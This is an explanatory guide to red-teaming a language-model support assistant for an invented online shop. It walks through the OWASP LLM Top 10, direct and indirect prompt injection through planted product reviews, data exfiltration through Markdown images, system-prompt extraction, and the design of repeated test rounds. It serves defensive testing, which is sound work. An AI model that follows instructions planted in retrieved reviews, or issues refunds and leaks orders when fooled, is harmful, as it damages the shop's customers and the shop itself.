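# Red-teaming web applications built on language models: rounds, attack success rates and OWASP categories

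## The application, the exercise and the OWASP list

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and writes text in response. Companies now build LLMs into websites, for instance as a support chat or a search box that answers in full sentences. In an LLM-integrated web application, the model reads text from users or third parties, and the application shows, stores or acts on what the model writes. In a red-team exercise, testers attack the application with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before others do. They often file the results under the ten categories of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security. The current edition of its LLM list dates from August 2026.

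### The parts of the application

The example application is a support assistant for an invented online shop that sells kitchen equipment. It answers questions in a chat window, using the shop's help articles and customers' product reviews. It can also look up orders, issue refunds and send email. It writes its replies in Markdown, a notation that uses typed symbols to mark headings, links and images.

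Suppose a logged-in customer asks whether her kettle has shipped and whether other buyers find it noisy. The front end, which runs in her browser, sends the question to the shop's server with a cookie that identifies her session. An input filter on the server checks the question for known attack patterns and lets it through. The server then searches the retrieval store, which holds the help articles and reviews. Each passage has an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that passages on similar subjects lie close together, and the search returns the passages nearest to the question. Developers call this arrangement retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

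Next the server assembles the model's input, starting with the system prompt, which contains the shop's standing instructions on tone, refund rules and subjects to avoid. The server then adds descriptions of the tools (functions the server can run at the model's request), the conversation so far, the retrieved passages and the customer's question. The model responds with a request to run the order lookup on her order number. The server runs it, adds the result to the input and calls the model again, which then writes a reply in prose. An output filter checks the reply for things like card numbers. The browser turns the Markdown into a formatted message, and the server stores the conversation on an admin page for support staff.

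Untrusted text entered that request through more than the chat box. Strangers wrote the reviews, and the order record may contain a delivery note typed by a customer. Any field that ends up in the model's input can carry untrusted text, including fields the developers never thought of as input. Nastaj (2025), in *From the AI Red Teaming Diary*, describes a bank's application in which users could create their own assistants. The assistant refused to produce abusive text when he put the request in the instructions field. But the application also copied the assistant's name into the system prompt, and the same sort of request worked when he put it in the name.

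Output takes effect at other points. It can trigger a refund or send an email that can't be recalled. If a reply contains an image with an outside address, many browsers automatically request that address and send any data it contains to the outside server. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) notes that the new edition explicitly covers this way of extracting data. A stored conversation can also take effect later, on someone else's machine. In one of Nastaj's tests, for a logistics company, a script he typed into the customer chat ran in the administrator's browser when the administrator opened the conversation.

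The shop faces attackers with different kinds of access. An anonymous visitor has only the chat box. A logged-in customer has real orders, and so has legitimate access to the order lookup, refund and email tools. An attacker who writes a product review doesn't need to open the chat. The review stays in the retrieval store until another customer asks about that product, and then enters a session that has that customer's permissions.

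### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is direct if the attacker types it into the application, and indirect if the application fetches it from elsewhere, as the shop assistant does with a review. OWASP defines the term more broadly, as any input that alters the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). Under that definition, an honest user can cause a prompt injection by accident. The narrower definition suits a red-team exercise, which always has an attacker.

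The weakness comes from the way a model receives its input. Respan, a vendor of testing software, contrasts this with databases. A programmer can send a database the command and the values separately (a "parameterised query"), so the database never mistakes a customer's surname for a command. A model receives the system prompt, the customer's question, the reviews and the tool results as one stream of tokens (word fragments), with no enforced boundary between them. Developers train models to give the system prompt priority, and filters catch some attacks. These measures make injection rarer but do not rule it out. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the penetration-testing firm Citadelo, states that no reliable prevention exists today.

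OWASP therefore advises, in a passage quoted by Invicti, "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." It recommends building the surrounding system so that a fooled model breaks nothing important. In the shop, the refund tool should check in ordinary code that the order belongs to the customer in the session and qualifies for a refund, and that the amount does not exceed what she paid. An injection can then still change what the model requests, but the server will reject an improper refund.

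If the shop does this properly, indirect injection is probably the greater worry. A customer who fools the assistant in his own session gets, at most, what the server would allow him anyway. An attacker who plants instructions in a product review can use someone else's permissions, and one review can reach every customer who asks about the product until the shop deletes it. But this attack is harder to carry out. The search has to pick that review out of many, and the model has to follow the review's instructions despite everything else in its input, in a conversation the attacker cannot see or steer.

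Prompt injection causes damage through what it makes the application do. Outpost24's *OWASP Top 10 LLM Risks Explained* describes a case very similar to the shop, in which an attacker uses prompt injection on a support assistant with access to customer and billing systems, and the assistant issues unauthorised refunds or exposes customer records.

### Benchmarks, penetration tests and red-team exercises

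A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a fixed scoring method, usually run on the bare model so that the scores of different models are comparable. The shop cannot use such a score to learn whether its refund tool checks who owns an order, because the benchmark contains no refund tool. An attacker also rewrites a prompt when it fails, while benchmark prompts stay the same. A model that refuses 99 of 100 benchmark prompts can therefore still be part of an application that leaks orders, and an easily manipulated model can do little harm if its tools have strict checks.

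In a conventional penetration test, specialists search a system for flaws in its code and configuration, such as a missing access check or a page that runs untrusted scripts. One demonstration is generally enough to prove a flaw, since the same request will produce the same result again, and the report is a list of flaws. In a red-team exercise on an LLM-integrated application, the testers start by choosing a harmful outcome. They try to cause it by any method the rules of the exercise allow, such as persuading the model, planting a document or exploiting an ordinary bug. Then they repeat the attack and count how often it works.

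Penetration testing and red-teaming overlap in practice, and firms use the names loosely. In one of Nastaj's findings, certain special characters in the chat made a logistics company's application fail and return an error containing the client's entire settings record, in one case including the secret key to a connected AI service. Any competent penetration tester might have found this bug, which didn't depend on the model's judgement. It still belongs in the results of a red-team exercise, because a real attacker could exploit it regardless of which discipline it falls under.

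### Why the result is a rate

A model writes one token at a time, choosing each from a probability distribution, and most applications leave some randomness in the choice. The same message sent in two fresh sessions can produce a refusal in one and another customer's address in the other. Developers can set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero, but responses often still vary because hosting services process requests in varying batches, and tiny rounding differences can change which token the model chooses. Responses can also vary because the shop's retrieval store changes whenever someone posts a review.

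A single clean test is very weak evidence that an assistant is safe against a message, because the same message often works on some tries and fails on others. Suppose an attack works one time in twenty. A tester who tries it once will see it fail 95% of the time. An attacker who tries it fifty times, which a script can do in minutes, has about a 92% chance of at least one success if the tries are independent.

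Some steps in the chain are not random, though. In Nastaj's logistics case, the admin page was at fault whatever the model wrote, because the script was in the customer's own message. In the shop, an order lookup that checks ownership in code will refuse every request for a stranger's order. Repeated attempts are useful for testing steps that depend on the model, but it makes more sense to check the others by reading the code or testing it directly.

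Counting needs fixed terms:

- A goal is one specific bad outcome that the attacker tries to bring about, such as reading another customer's order.
- An attack is one particular way of pursuing a goal. A logged-in customer might claim to be the other customer's husband, or a review might carry instructions for the assistant.
- An attempt is one run of one attack against the application, from a fresh session unless the testers state otherwise.
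- The judge is whatever decides if an attempt succeeded: a rule, a program, another model or a person.
- A finding is a recorded weakness, with its evidence, cause, severity, owner and status.
- A round is one period of testing against a frozen version of the application, followed by fixes.

If the testers send the husband message 20 times and the judge counts four successes, the attack success rate (ASR) is 20% of attempts. They could also report the share of goals reached at least once, which may be far higher, so an ASR is hard to interpret unless its author states the denominator. The four successes probably count as a single finding. If the order lookup never checks who owns the order, the shop has one flaw to fix, and the review with planted instructions may exploit the same flaw.

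### The ten categories

OWASP (2026) published the current list on 3 August 2026. The names and order below match those in SC Media's article, produced in partnership with OWASP, and in Invicti, Citadelo and Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. The table in Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* puts unbounded consumption last, but the article's text puts improper output handling tenth, as the other sources do, so the table looks like a mistake.

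| 2026 | Category | 2025 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 | Prompt injection | LLM01 | Input changes the model's behaviour in a way the developer did not intend |
| LLM02 | Sensitive information disclosure | LLM02 | Confidential or personal data gets out through an unauthorised channel |
| LLM03 | Excessive agency | LLM06 | The model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job needs, so a bad output can become a damaging action |
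| LLM04 | Supply chain | LLM03 | A model, dataset or other component from outside is compromised, or is not what its label claims |
| LLM05 | Data and model poisoning | LLM04 | Someone tampers with the model, or with data that it learns from or retrieves |
| LLM06 | Unbounded consumption | LLM10 | Uncontrolled use of the model causes outages or huge bills, or lets someone copy the model |
| LLM07 | Misinformation | LLM09 | A wrong but credible output influences a person, a program or an action |
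| LLM08 | Hidden context exposure | LLM07, as "System prompt leakage" | An outsider extracts or reconstructs instructions, tool descriptions or policies not meant for users |
| LLM09 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | LLM08 | Flaws in similarity search let an attacker steer what it returns or reach other people's data |
| LLM10 | Improper output handling | LLM05 | Another component uses the model's output without checking or cleaning it |

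Eight of the ten categories have a new number, so a number without a year is ambiguous. Writing in October 2025, Nastaj labels one of his findings LLM10. He had sent a chatbot 100 requests to pick out words from a large uploaded file, and the application went down for about ten minutes. The label was correct at the time, when LLM10 was unbounded consumption, but LLM10 is now improper output handling. Including the year in the identifier, as in LLM06:2026, avoids the confusion.

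The order of the OWASP list deserves less weight than it tends to get. OWASP used to rank by a vote of practitioners alone. Invicti reports that for 2026 the vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and a collection of 7,714 recorded incidents for one quarter. Of those incidents, 6,639 had enough detail to classify. On the incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect", in which teams work hard to prevent injection and so fewer clean cases reach the public databases. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if victims rarely noticed an injection, or if the databases recorded the resulting leak and not its cause. Misinformation showed the opposite pattern, ranking near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident record. The ranking also describes LLM applications in general, so a shop whose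 assistant can pay out refunds should set its priorities by what that assistant can do.

The categories also overlap. According to Respan, OWASP distinguishes some of them. For example, misinformation concerns wrong output, while improper output handling concerns unsafe use of output, whether or not the output is correct. But a planted review that leads to an improper refund involves both prompt injection and excessive agency, so testers need to agree before they start which category such cases count towards.

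OWASP (2025) released a separate list for models that act on their own, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, on 10 December 2025. Its first entry, agent goal hijack, includes cases OWASP saw in which hidden prompts were used to steal data through office assistants. Invicti describes the two lists as separating a model that is a component of an application from a model that is an actor, with tools to invoke, memory that lasts between sessions and effects on other systems. The shop assistant is close to being an actor because its tools move money and send email, but it acts only when a customer writes to it and remembers nothing between conversations. The LLM list fits it well enough, with the agentic list as a second reference for the refund and email tools. If the shop later lets the assistant process a queue of refund claims overnight unsupervised, the testers will need both lists.

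## Planning the exercise and dividing it into rounds

The owner of the shop assistant has to make several decisions before anyone attacks it, and most of them affect how to interpret the success rates. An assistant that reveals a stranger's order in 2% of attempts by a casual visitor may do so far more often for a tester who has read its system prompt. The plan therefore has to record who the attackers are, what they know and what the rules allow them to access.

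### The planning decisions

The objective works best as a question whose answer would change what the shop does. One example is "Can a customer or a reviewer use the assistant to get money or someone else's data?", because the shop could launch without the refund tool if the answer is yes. "Is the assistant secure?" is too vague. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper by the UK's communications regulator, distinguishes open-ended exercises, which look for any unexpected risk, from targeted ones, which concentrate on named harms. An exercise in rounds has to be mostly targeted, because the team can only compare success rates for goals that stay the same, but trying new attacks can still reveal some unexpected risks.

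The shop next decides which systems are in scope. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) recommends stating precisely which systems and kinds of test are included and excluded. The shop puts its own server, filters, retrieval store, tools and admin page in scope. It excludes the payment company, the email service and the model provider's servers, because it can't give permission to attack other companies' property. It should also read the provider's terms. Ofcom reports that some model developers prohibit outside red-teaming and may suspend the accounts of people who do it. If the testers share an account with the live assistant, a suspension would take down customer support, so they need a separate account and preferably the provider's written agreement.

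Testing on a copy of the application protects customers, but the copy has to resemble the original. The retrieval store is easy to get wrong. If the live store holds 50,000 reviews and the copy holds 50, searches will return a planted review far more often in the copy, and indirect injection will look easier than it is.

The team then chooses which attackers to imitate, which affects the tools it needs. *AI Red Teaming Design*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, gives the example of a red team hired by a bank. Lockpicks may be essential for testing the building's security, but they can make staff suspicious of a tester trying to talk his way in. Similarly, a script that sends thousands of chat messages won't test what an attacker could do through a product review. The shop picks the anonymous visitor, the logged-in customer and the review writer. It leaves out dishonest employees,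 and the plan should mention this, or readers of the final report may assume the testers tried attacks by employees and failed.

Planners also choose how much the testers know about the application. Black-box testers see only what any user sees, while grey-box testers get some inside information, such as the system prompt. OWASP cautions that black-box testing doesn't suit every LLM application, and suggests grey-box or "assumed breach" tests for applications deeply integrated into a business. An assumed-breach test starts as if the attacker has already got past some defence. I expect most organisations to get more from grey-box testing, because testers would otherwise spend their few days guessing at details that real attackers have months to work out.

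An assumed-breach test also saves attempts. To test a planted review, the testers can put it directly into the model's input and count how often the model follows the review's instructions. Separately, they count how often the search returns that review for a relevant question. If the search returns it 10% of the time and the model then follows the instructions 30% of the time, the attack should work in about 3% of conversations about that product. Measuring the 3% rate with the full attack would take many more attempts, and the result wouldn't show which of the two steps to fix.

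Permission should be in writing, from someone with the authority to give it. OWASP groups the rules of engagement under operational guidelines (such as approved tools, contacts and emergency procedures), safety controls (such as data handling and the ability to roll back changes) and ethical boundaries (such as privacy and restricted content). The shop's security staff also need a way to recognise test traffic. Otherwise they might block the testers halfway through or, worse, dismiss a real attack as part of the exercise.

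Stop conditions are events that halt testing immediately. For the shop, testing stops if a real customer's data appears in a reply, real money moves, an email leaves the test domain, signs of a genuine intruder appear, or the model bill exceeds an agreed cap. The plan names one person whom any tester can phone to stop the exercise, and one who decides when it resumes.

The testers need at least two customer accounts, so that they can try to read one account's orders from the other without touching a real person's. Each planted order contains a canary, a unique string that proves a leak if it appears in the wrong place. Refunds go through the payment company's test mode. The team also has to restore the data between attempts. If the first of 20 attempts gets an order refunded, the refund tool will reject the other 19 because the order has already been refunded, and the measured success rate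 will be 5% however weak the defences are.

The last decision is the budget. Ofcom estimates that a first exercise with 12 staff and 10,000 prompts would take a hypothetical social media company 143 person-days. Running the attacks takes 55 days, assembling the team, setting the scope and developing scenarios take 43, and analysis and reporting take 45. The estimate excludes fixing any problems found. A small company may need far fewer days, but the attacks will probably still take less than half the time.

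The number of attempts needed depends on how rare a success the shop wants to catch. As an example of a threshold for repeated trials, OWASP describes flagging a prompt that succeeds after 15 attempts. An attack that works one time in 20 has only about a 54% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 independent attempts, and the team would need 59 attempts to raise that chance to 95%. The shop settles on 20 attempts for each of 40 attacks in its replay set, the fixed set it will run every round, for a total of 800 attempts per round. Several attacks pursue the same goal, so a rare weakness has more than one chance to show up.

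### Attackers, defenders and scorers

Attackers try to reach the goals, defenders build and repair the application, and scorers decide which attempts succeeded. OWASP expects the red team to find problems and "purple" or "blue" teams to fix them (blue teams defend, and purple teams combine attackers and defenders). Ofcom describes the red team itself as working on the fixes, and in its cost estimate the same two specialists plan the exercise, analyse the results and draft the report. Combining roles is cheaper, and people who found a flaw often understand it best, but it creates problems when the shop wants to measure progress.

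People who both attack and defend an application tend to block only the exact attacks they wrote. They might filter the wording of one request, run it again and see the success rate drop to zero, although a paraphrase still works. They will also find it hard to come up with attacks they didn't consider when building the defenses.

Attackers who score their own work have a reason to score it generously. If the assistant replies that it "has started looking into" a refund but never calls the refund tool, the attacker may still count a success, especially if his pay depends on it. Ofcom describes how Snap, the company behind Snapchat, paid outside hackers for each vulnerability they found in its AI features. Such payments can motivate attackers to persist, but someone who isn't claiming them should approve them.

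Defenders who score the attacks have the opposite temptation, to dismiss successful ones. They can argue that the leaked address was probably public, or that no real customer would ask such a question. Some of these arguments will be right, which makes the bias hard to spot.

A small company may have only three people, one in each role. If it has two, one should attack and the other defend, and someone from outside the project should score a sample of the attempts. Scorers should see the conversations in random order, without labels showing which round they come from, because expecting improvement may bias their scores. OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* can help shops that hire outsiders tell meaningful tests from superficial, "jailbreak-only" services. A jailbreak gets a model to ignore its safety training, and this is only a small part of what could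 go wrong in the shop.

### Two published processes

OWASP divides the evaluation into four areas. Model evaluation covers weaknesses in the model itself. Implementation testing covers the system prompt, filters and retrieval. System evaluation, called infrastructure assessment in the guide's summary, covers the other components and the supply chain. Runtime analysis covers what happens when people and other software rely on the output, for example when a support worker approves whatever the assistant recommends.

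The areas help the team decide where a fix belongs. In OWASP's example of a Markdown image vulnerability, controls on the model's output can reduce the problem while the surrounding system sanitizes the image URLs. The shop rents its model and can't retrain it, so it should spend most of its effort on implementation and system testing, where it can make changes.

The guide then lists eleven activities:

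1. Set the scope and targets.
2. Find or develop the datasets, attack tools and other resources.
3. Schedule and coordinate the work.
4. Run the tests.
5. Report the results.
6. Hold a debrief.
7. Correct the report or update the tests if necessary.
8. Pass the risks to risk management, which decides how to deal with them.
9. Review how the testing itself went.
10. Test again after the fixes.
11. Report and debrief on the second test, and pass on any remaining risks.

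Teams can easily leave the seventh and ninth activities out of a plan. In the seventh, defenders can point out, for example, that a "leaked" order belonged to the tester's own account. In the ninth, the team can acknowledge problems such as a judge that missed half the successes, and fix them before the next round.

Ofcom's process has four steps: assemble the team and set objectives, develop attacks and run them, analyse the outputs, and act on the findings. The first step covers roughly the first three OWASP activities. Ofcom's analysis step includes the attack success rate, whereas OWASP's list has no separate analysis step between running the tests and reporting them. Ofcom's four steps don't include the retest in OWASP's list, although Ofcom separately recommends a new assessment after every major development. Ofcom is mainly concerned with harmful content, such as material promoting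 eating disorders, so its process needs additions for an assistant that can move money.

Neither sequence is enough to measure improvement across several rounds. Ofcom acknowledges that red-team results are hard to compare, even within one organisation, because each exercise uses its own attacks. The replay set addresses this by keeping some attacks the same across rounds.

OWASP has since produced a longer document, a GenAI Red Teaming Manual with an eight-phase method. OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* page lists version 1.0, and NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to the manual, described it in July 2026 as a draft open for public comment. The phases are planning, reconnaissance, mapping the points of attack, exploitation, persistence and escalation, measuring the impact, evaluation and reporting, and remediation. According to NeuralTrust, the last phase turns successful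 attacks into regression tests, which developers run automatically to check that an old fault hasn't returned. These tests are similar to a replay set, but a replay set should also include attacks that failed at first, so that the team notices if a fix allows one of them to succeed.

### The order of the rounds

The exercise starts with a trial run to test the judge. The team runs a few dozen attempts, some with the defences switched off so that successes are certain, and people label each result by hand. If the judge often disagrees with them, the team fixes it before the first round. Changing the judge after that round would make the round's figures useless for comparison, unless the team had kept every conversation and could score them all again.

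Round 1 is the baseline. The team freezes the application and runs the whole replay set before the defenders fix anything, even obvious flaws, because otherwise nobody can tell how much the fixes helped. The attackers should also write some fresh attacks in this round, so that the team can compare them with fresh attacks from later rounds.

A period for fixes follows. Experts told Ofcom that firms find it difficult to add safeguards and sometimes skip this step because they are eager to launch. Fixes that companies announce may also not work. Ofcom cites 2023 tests of chatbots from OpenAI and Google by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. Five months after both companies had reportedly strengthened their safeguards, the chatbots were still producing false narratives to the same degree.

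In each later round, the team reruns the replay set unchanged, and then people who have studied the new defences try fresh attacks. The replay set measures whether the application handles the old attacks better, and the fresh attacks measure whether someone who knows about the fixes can get around them. A team that runs only the replay set will eventually have an application that is very good at stopping the 40 attacks in the set but may still fail against others.

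### What to freeze and log

The team freezes seven settings for the whole of each round.

| Setting | What to freeze | What can happen if it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The dated version name, if the provider offers one | The model follows the same attack more or less often |
| System prompt | The exact text, including tool descriptions | One new sentence blocks an attack or makes it easier |
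| Retrieval index | The articles, reviews and embeddings, and the number of passages the search returns | A new review pushes the planted one out of the results |
| Filter settings | The rules, thresholds and version of any filtering model | Attacks that reached the model on Monday stop at the filter on Tuesday |
| Tool permissions | The available tools, their limits and the accounts they run under | A refund request fails for reasons that have nothing to do with the model |
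| Sampling settings | The temperature, other randomness settings and maximum reply length | Rare replies become more or less common |
| Judge | Its written rules, or its model version and instructions | The same reply counts as a success one day and a failure the next |

For each attempt, the log should include the time, the attack's identifier, the account, the complete input to the model, any tool requests and results, the reply before and after filtering, and the judge's decision. OWASP recommends tamper-proof logs of prompts at every stage, including before and after retrieval. Without records of the intermediate stages, the team may know that an attack failed but not whether the filter stopped it, the search didn't return the planted review, or the model didn't follow the instructions.

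Freezing the application can conflict with protecting customers. If the testers find during a round that anyone can read any order, the shop should repair the live site that day. It can finish the round on the frozen copy.

### When the provider changes the model

The shop doesn't control the model, and the provider may replace it without warning. Many providers offer both a dated version name and a general name that points to newer versions over time. An application that uses the general name can suddenly behave differently even if no one at the shop has changed it.

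Suppose the team spreads its 800 replay attempts over four days. On Monday and Tuesday, it runs 400 attempts and 80 succeed, a rate of 20%. The provider updates the model on Tuesday night. On Wednesday and Thursday, the team runs the other 400 attempts and 32 succeed, a rate of 8%. The team reports the round's attack success rate as 112 out of 800, or 14%, which matches neither version of the application. If it ran the prompt injection attacks first and the data disclosure attacks later, it may also conclude that the assistant resists data disclosure better than prompt injection, when only the model update lowered the rate.

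A model update between rounds can be even more misleading. If the defenders rewrite the system prompt after round 1 and the success rate falls from 20% to 8% in round 2, they will naturally credit the rewrite. To check, the team can run the round 1 application, with its old system prompt, on the new model. If that also gives 8%, the rewrite probably did little. This is a good reason to keep a complete copy of every frozen version.

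Using a dated version name for the model prevents most of these problems, though providers retire old versions and may change their filters separately. The team can also run the replay set by script in a single day, which makes an update during the run less likely, and in random order, so that an update won't affect one category more than another.

Fresh attacks take longer, so it helps to repeat one known attack every morning to check whether the system has changed. If that attack normally works 20% of the time, 50 attempts should give about ten successes. Two or fewer would happen by chance only about once in 800 mornings, so the team should stop and investigate. Seven or fewer would happen about one morning in five even if nothing had changed, so the check detects large changes but can miss small ones. It also helps to ask ordinary questions with known good answers. OWASP's *AI security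 testing* describes this kind of check as a way to detect altered behaviour, including gradual drift.

### How many rounds, and when to stop

With the same total budget, the shop could run a few long rounds or many short ones. Short rounds get flaws to the defenders sooner and leave the provider less time to change something during a round. But every round, however short, requires work such as preparing a frozen copy, resetting the data, scoring and reporting. Short rounds also give the attackers little time to study new defences, so the fresh attacks may be small variations on old ones.

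Shorter rounds also give noisier results. If a team divides 2,400 attempts into three rounds of 800, an attack success rate of 10% will vary by about two percentage points either way through chance, compared with about four points in twelve rounds of 200. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because repeated attempts at the same attack tend to succeed or fail together.

For most applications, a few rounds of about a week each seem the better choice, with automated runs of the replay set after every significant change between rounds. These runs catch old faults that return, but they can't replace a round because they don't include new attacks.

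Exit criteria are the results that would let the shop end the exercise and launch. Ofcom advises setting safety thresholds and keeping open the option of cancelling a release. The shop should write its criteria before round 1, because everyone involved will have a stake in the decision later. Suppose three attempts out of 800 still reveal another customer's order after round 3. The server is supposed to refuse every such request, so even one success means that a check is missing or broken. But if the launch advertising starts on Monday, the marketing manager will think three in 800 is very low.

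The shop adopts five criteria:

- No attempt reads another customer's order or obtains a refund that the server should refuse.
- For goals that depend mainly on the model's judgement, such as getting the assistant to misstate the returns policy, no more than 5% of replay attempts succeed.
- Two attackers spend a full round on fresh attacks without producing a new finding of high or critical severity.
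- The assistant still answers at least 95% of a fixed set of ordinary customer questions correctly.
- No high or critical finding from an earlier round remains open.

The fourth criterion matters because an assistant that refuses everything would easily pass the first two. The 5% and 95% figures are business judgements, and another shop could reasonably choose different ones. If a team discovers in round 1 that a criterion makes no sense, it can change the criterion, but it should record the reason and make the change before the next round starts, while nobody knows which result the change will favour.

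### The shop's schedule over three rounds

The shop has two attackers, two defenders and one scorer, and plans for ten weeks. That is within the range for larger companies. Ofcom learned that Google's exercises typically last one and a half to three months.

| Week | Stage | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planning | Agree the scope, permission, stop conditions and exit criteria; create accounts and planted data; finish the replay set |
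| 2 | Trial run | Run 60 attempts, compare the judge with human labels and repair it |
| 3 | Round 1, the baseline | Run 800 replay attempts and 400 attempts with fresh attacks |
| 4–5 | Fixes | Defenders repair the causes of the findings; attackers stay out of the design |
| 6 | Round 2 | Run the same 800 replay attempts and 400 attempts with new fresh attacks |
| 7–8 | Fixes | Repair the remaining findings and anything the first fixes broke |
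| 9 | Round 3 | Run the same 800 replay attempts and 400 attempts with new fresh attacks |
| 10 | Decision | Compare the results with the exit criteria and decide on the launch |

On the Monday of each round, the team freezes the copy, checks the accounts and runs the replay set. From Tuesday to Thursday, the attackers read about the current defences and develop new attacks. They try many wordings, which the log records separately from the counted attempts. Once they have settled on 20 attacks, a script runs each one 20 times, using a new session each time. On Friday, the team scores the attempts and holds a debrief with the defenders.

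The scorer would need 20 hours to read all 1,200 conversations at a minute each. One of Ofcom's interviewees estimated that red teamers become saturated after about 20 hours of reviewing, so the shop uses a program to check for canaries and improper refunds. The scorer reads the unclear cases and a random sample of the rest.

The defenders receive the findings and enough evidence to understand the causes, but not the whole replay set. If they had all 40 attacks, they could unintentionally tune the filters to them, and the round 2 figures would then overstate how well the assistant resists attacks in general.

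If the application fails a criterion in round 3, the shop can keep the criterion and either pay for more fixes and a fourth round or launch a version that can't do the damage the criterion covers. For example, it could remove the assistant's refund tool so that the assistant can't issue improper refunds, and have support staff handle refunds by hand until the application meets the criterion in a later round. Removing the tool changes the application, so the team should run the replay set again before launch.

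## Building a test set by OWASP category

The shop's plan allows for 40 attacks in the replay set. To choose them, the team starts from the OWASP categories. A category is too broad to test directly, because a tester told to "try sensitive information disclosure" doesn't know which information to look for or who shouldn't see it. The team therefore turns each category into goals and then works out which attacks could reach them.

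### From a category to a goal

A testable goal specifies an attacker and an event that someone can look up afterwards, such as "A logged-in customer reads another customer's order." "The assistant handles personal data carelessly" isn't testable, because two people could read the same log and disagree about whether it happened.

OWASP's explanations of what causes each weakness are a good source of goals for the attacker. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* gives three root causes: excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. The shop's email tool has excessive functionality if it can write to any address, since the assistant only needs to write to the customer in the conversation. The order lookup has excessive permissions if it uses a database account that can read everyone's orders. The refund tool has excessive autonomy if it pays out large sums without a person's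 approval.

The team also needs to write a success condition for every goal before testing starts. OWASP's *AI security testing* recommends pairing each attack with its own detection method. When the goal is an action, it advises checking downstream systems for the effect, which usually works better than scanning the reply. For a refund, that means checking the payment company's test records.

| 2026 category | Goal | Success condition | Main method |
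|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt injection | A review makes the assistant carry out an instruction | The reply contains a code word that the review gives in two halves and asks the assistant to join | Attempts |
| LLM02 Sensitive information disclosure | A logged-in customer reads another customer's order | The canary from that order reaches the first customer's browser or inbox | Attempts |
| LLM03 Excessive agency | A customer gets a refund that the shop's rules forbid | The payment company's test records show the refund | Attempts |
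| LLM04 Supply chain | None that a customer or reviewer could pursue | None | Inspection |
| LLM05 Data and model poisoning | A false review changes what the assistant tells other customers | The reply presents an invented product recall as fact | Inspection, with attempts for reviews |
| LLM06 Unbounded consumption | One account runs up a huge model bill | The cost per day exceeds a limit set in advance | Load and cost measurement |
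| LLM07 Misinformation | A customer gets the assistant to promise a longer return period than the policy allows | The reply states a period longer than the one in the help article | Accuracy check, with some attempts |
| LLM08 Hidden context exposure | A visitor obtains the confidential refund rules in the system prompt | The reply contains a canary sentence from the prompt, or correctly states several of the rules | Attempts |
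| LLM09 Vector and embedding weaknesses | A reviewer gets a kettle review in front of customers asking about other products | The search returns the review for a question about knives or pans | Attempts with varied questions |
| LLM10 Improper output handling | An image in a reply sends data to an outside server | The testers' own server receives a request containing the session's canary | Attempts |

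The prompt injection goal is deliberately harmless. An injection that leaks an order or triggers a refund also belongs to another category, so the test uses a code word to measure only whether the model follows a stranger's instructions. The review gives the word in two halves so that the judge doesn't count a success if the assistant just quotes the review to the customer.

The false recall is different because the review contains only a false claim and no instructions. A careful assistant would tell the customer that one reviewer mentions a recall and that the shop has no record of it. The team should ask the same questions before and after planting the review, in case the assistant sometimes invents recalls even without it.

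A canary sentence in the hidden context only catches exact copying. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* points out that attackers can work out many of a system prompt's rules by using the application and observing the results. Somebody therefore has to compare the replies with a list of the actual rules. OWASP also advises against treating the prompt as a secret, so a leak of the shop's refund rules may be a minor finding. A leaked password would be serious, and passwords should never be in the prompt.

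### Entry points and attack classes

Each goal can have several routes to it. The shop assistant has at least four entry points for untrusted text: the chat box, product reviews, delivery notes and the name on a customer's account. The team also sorts attacks into five classes:

- a plain request
- a false claim about the attacker's identity or authority
- a fictional or playful setting that makes the request look innocent
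- disguised text, such as unusual spelling or encoding
- a gradual approach over several messages

Eight of the goals in the table involve attempts. Crossing them with four entry points and five classes gives 160 combinations. Testing them all at 20 attempts each would take 3,200 attempts, four times the shop's replay budget for a round.

Testers can rule out many combinations quickly. The gradual approach needs a conversation, so it only works through the chat box, not through a review. OWASP also suggests setting aside attacks whose success the owner would accept, in case the owner's view changes. For example, the shop may not mind if a customer persuades the assistant to write a rude poem about kettles in his own chat.

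The team then chooses among the rest by how much damage a successful attack would do and how easily an attacker could try it. Afterwards, the team can still use the crossed list to find gaps. For example, if none of the 40 attacks uses a delivery note, the team can add one that does or record why it didn't.

Testers should place malicious reviews where the application could realistically encounter them. OWASP recommends planting test documents where ordinary questions are likely to retrieve them, and testing documents that rank lower in the search, since the application can retrieve passages its developers didn't expect. The testers should submit the review through the form real customers use, because pasting it straight into the retrieval store skips any check the shop runs on new reviews.

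### Categories that attempts cannot test

The search step usually returns the same passages for the same question, so repeating one question 20 times adds almost nothing. For the kettle review, the testers ask 20 different questions. Some retrieval tests don't need the model. If the shop kept staff-only articles in the same data store, the team could query the search directly as a customer and see whether any came back. OWASP counts returning a staff-only article as a failure even if the model then declines to use it.

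Tests for unbounded consumption need to measure load and cost. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* describes floods of requests, questions that take unusually heavy computation, and "denial of wallet", in which an attacker runs up the bill for a service that charges by use. The shop needs to know how much one person can make it spend. The share of expensive questions that get an answer isn't very informative, because one such question does no harm.

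Suppose an ordinary question costs the shop one cent, and the most expensive question the testers can devise costs 40 cents. With a limit of 60 questions an hour, one account can cost the shop up to $14.40 a day in ordinary questions, but an attacker can raise that to $576. Invicti reports that the 2026 edition calls for spending caps and controls based on tokens, because counting requests is no longer enough. When testing the request limit itself, the team can replace the model with a program that returns a fixed reply, to avoid flooding the provider's servers.

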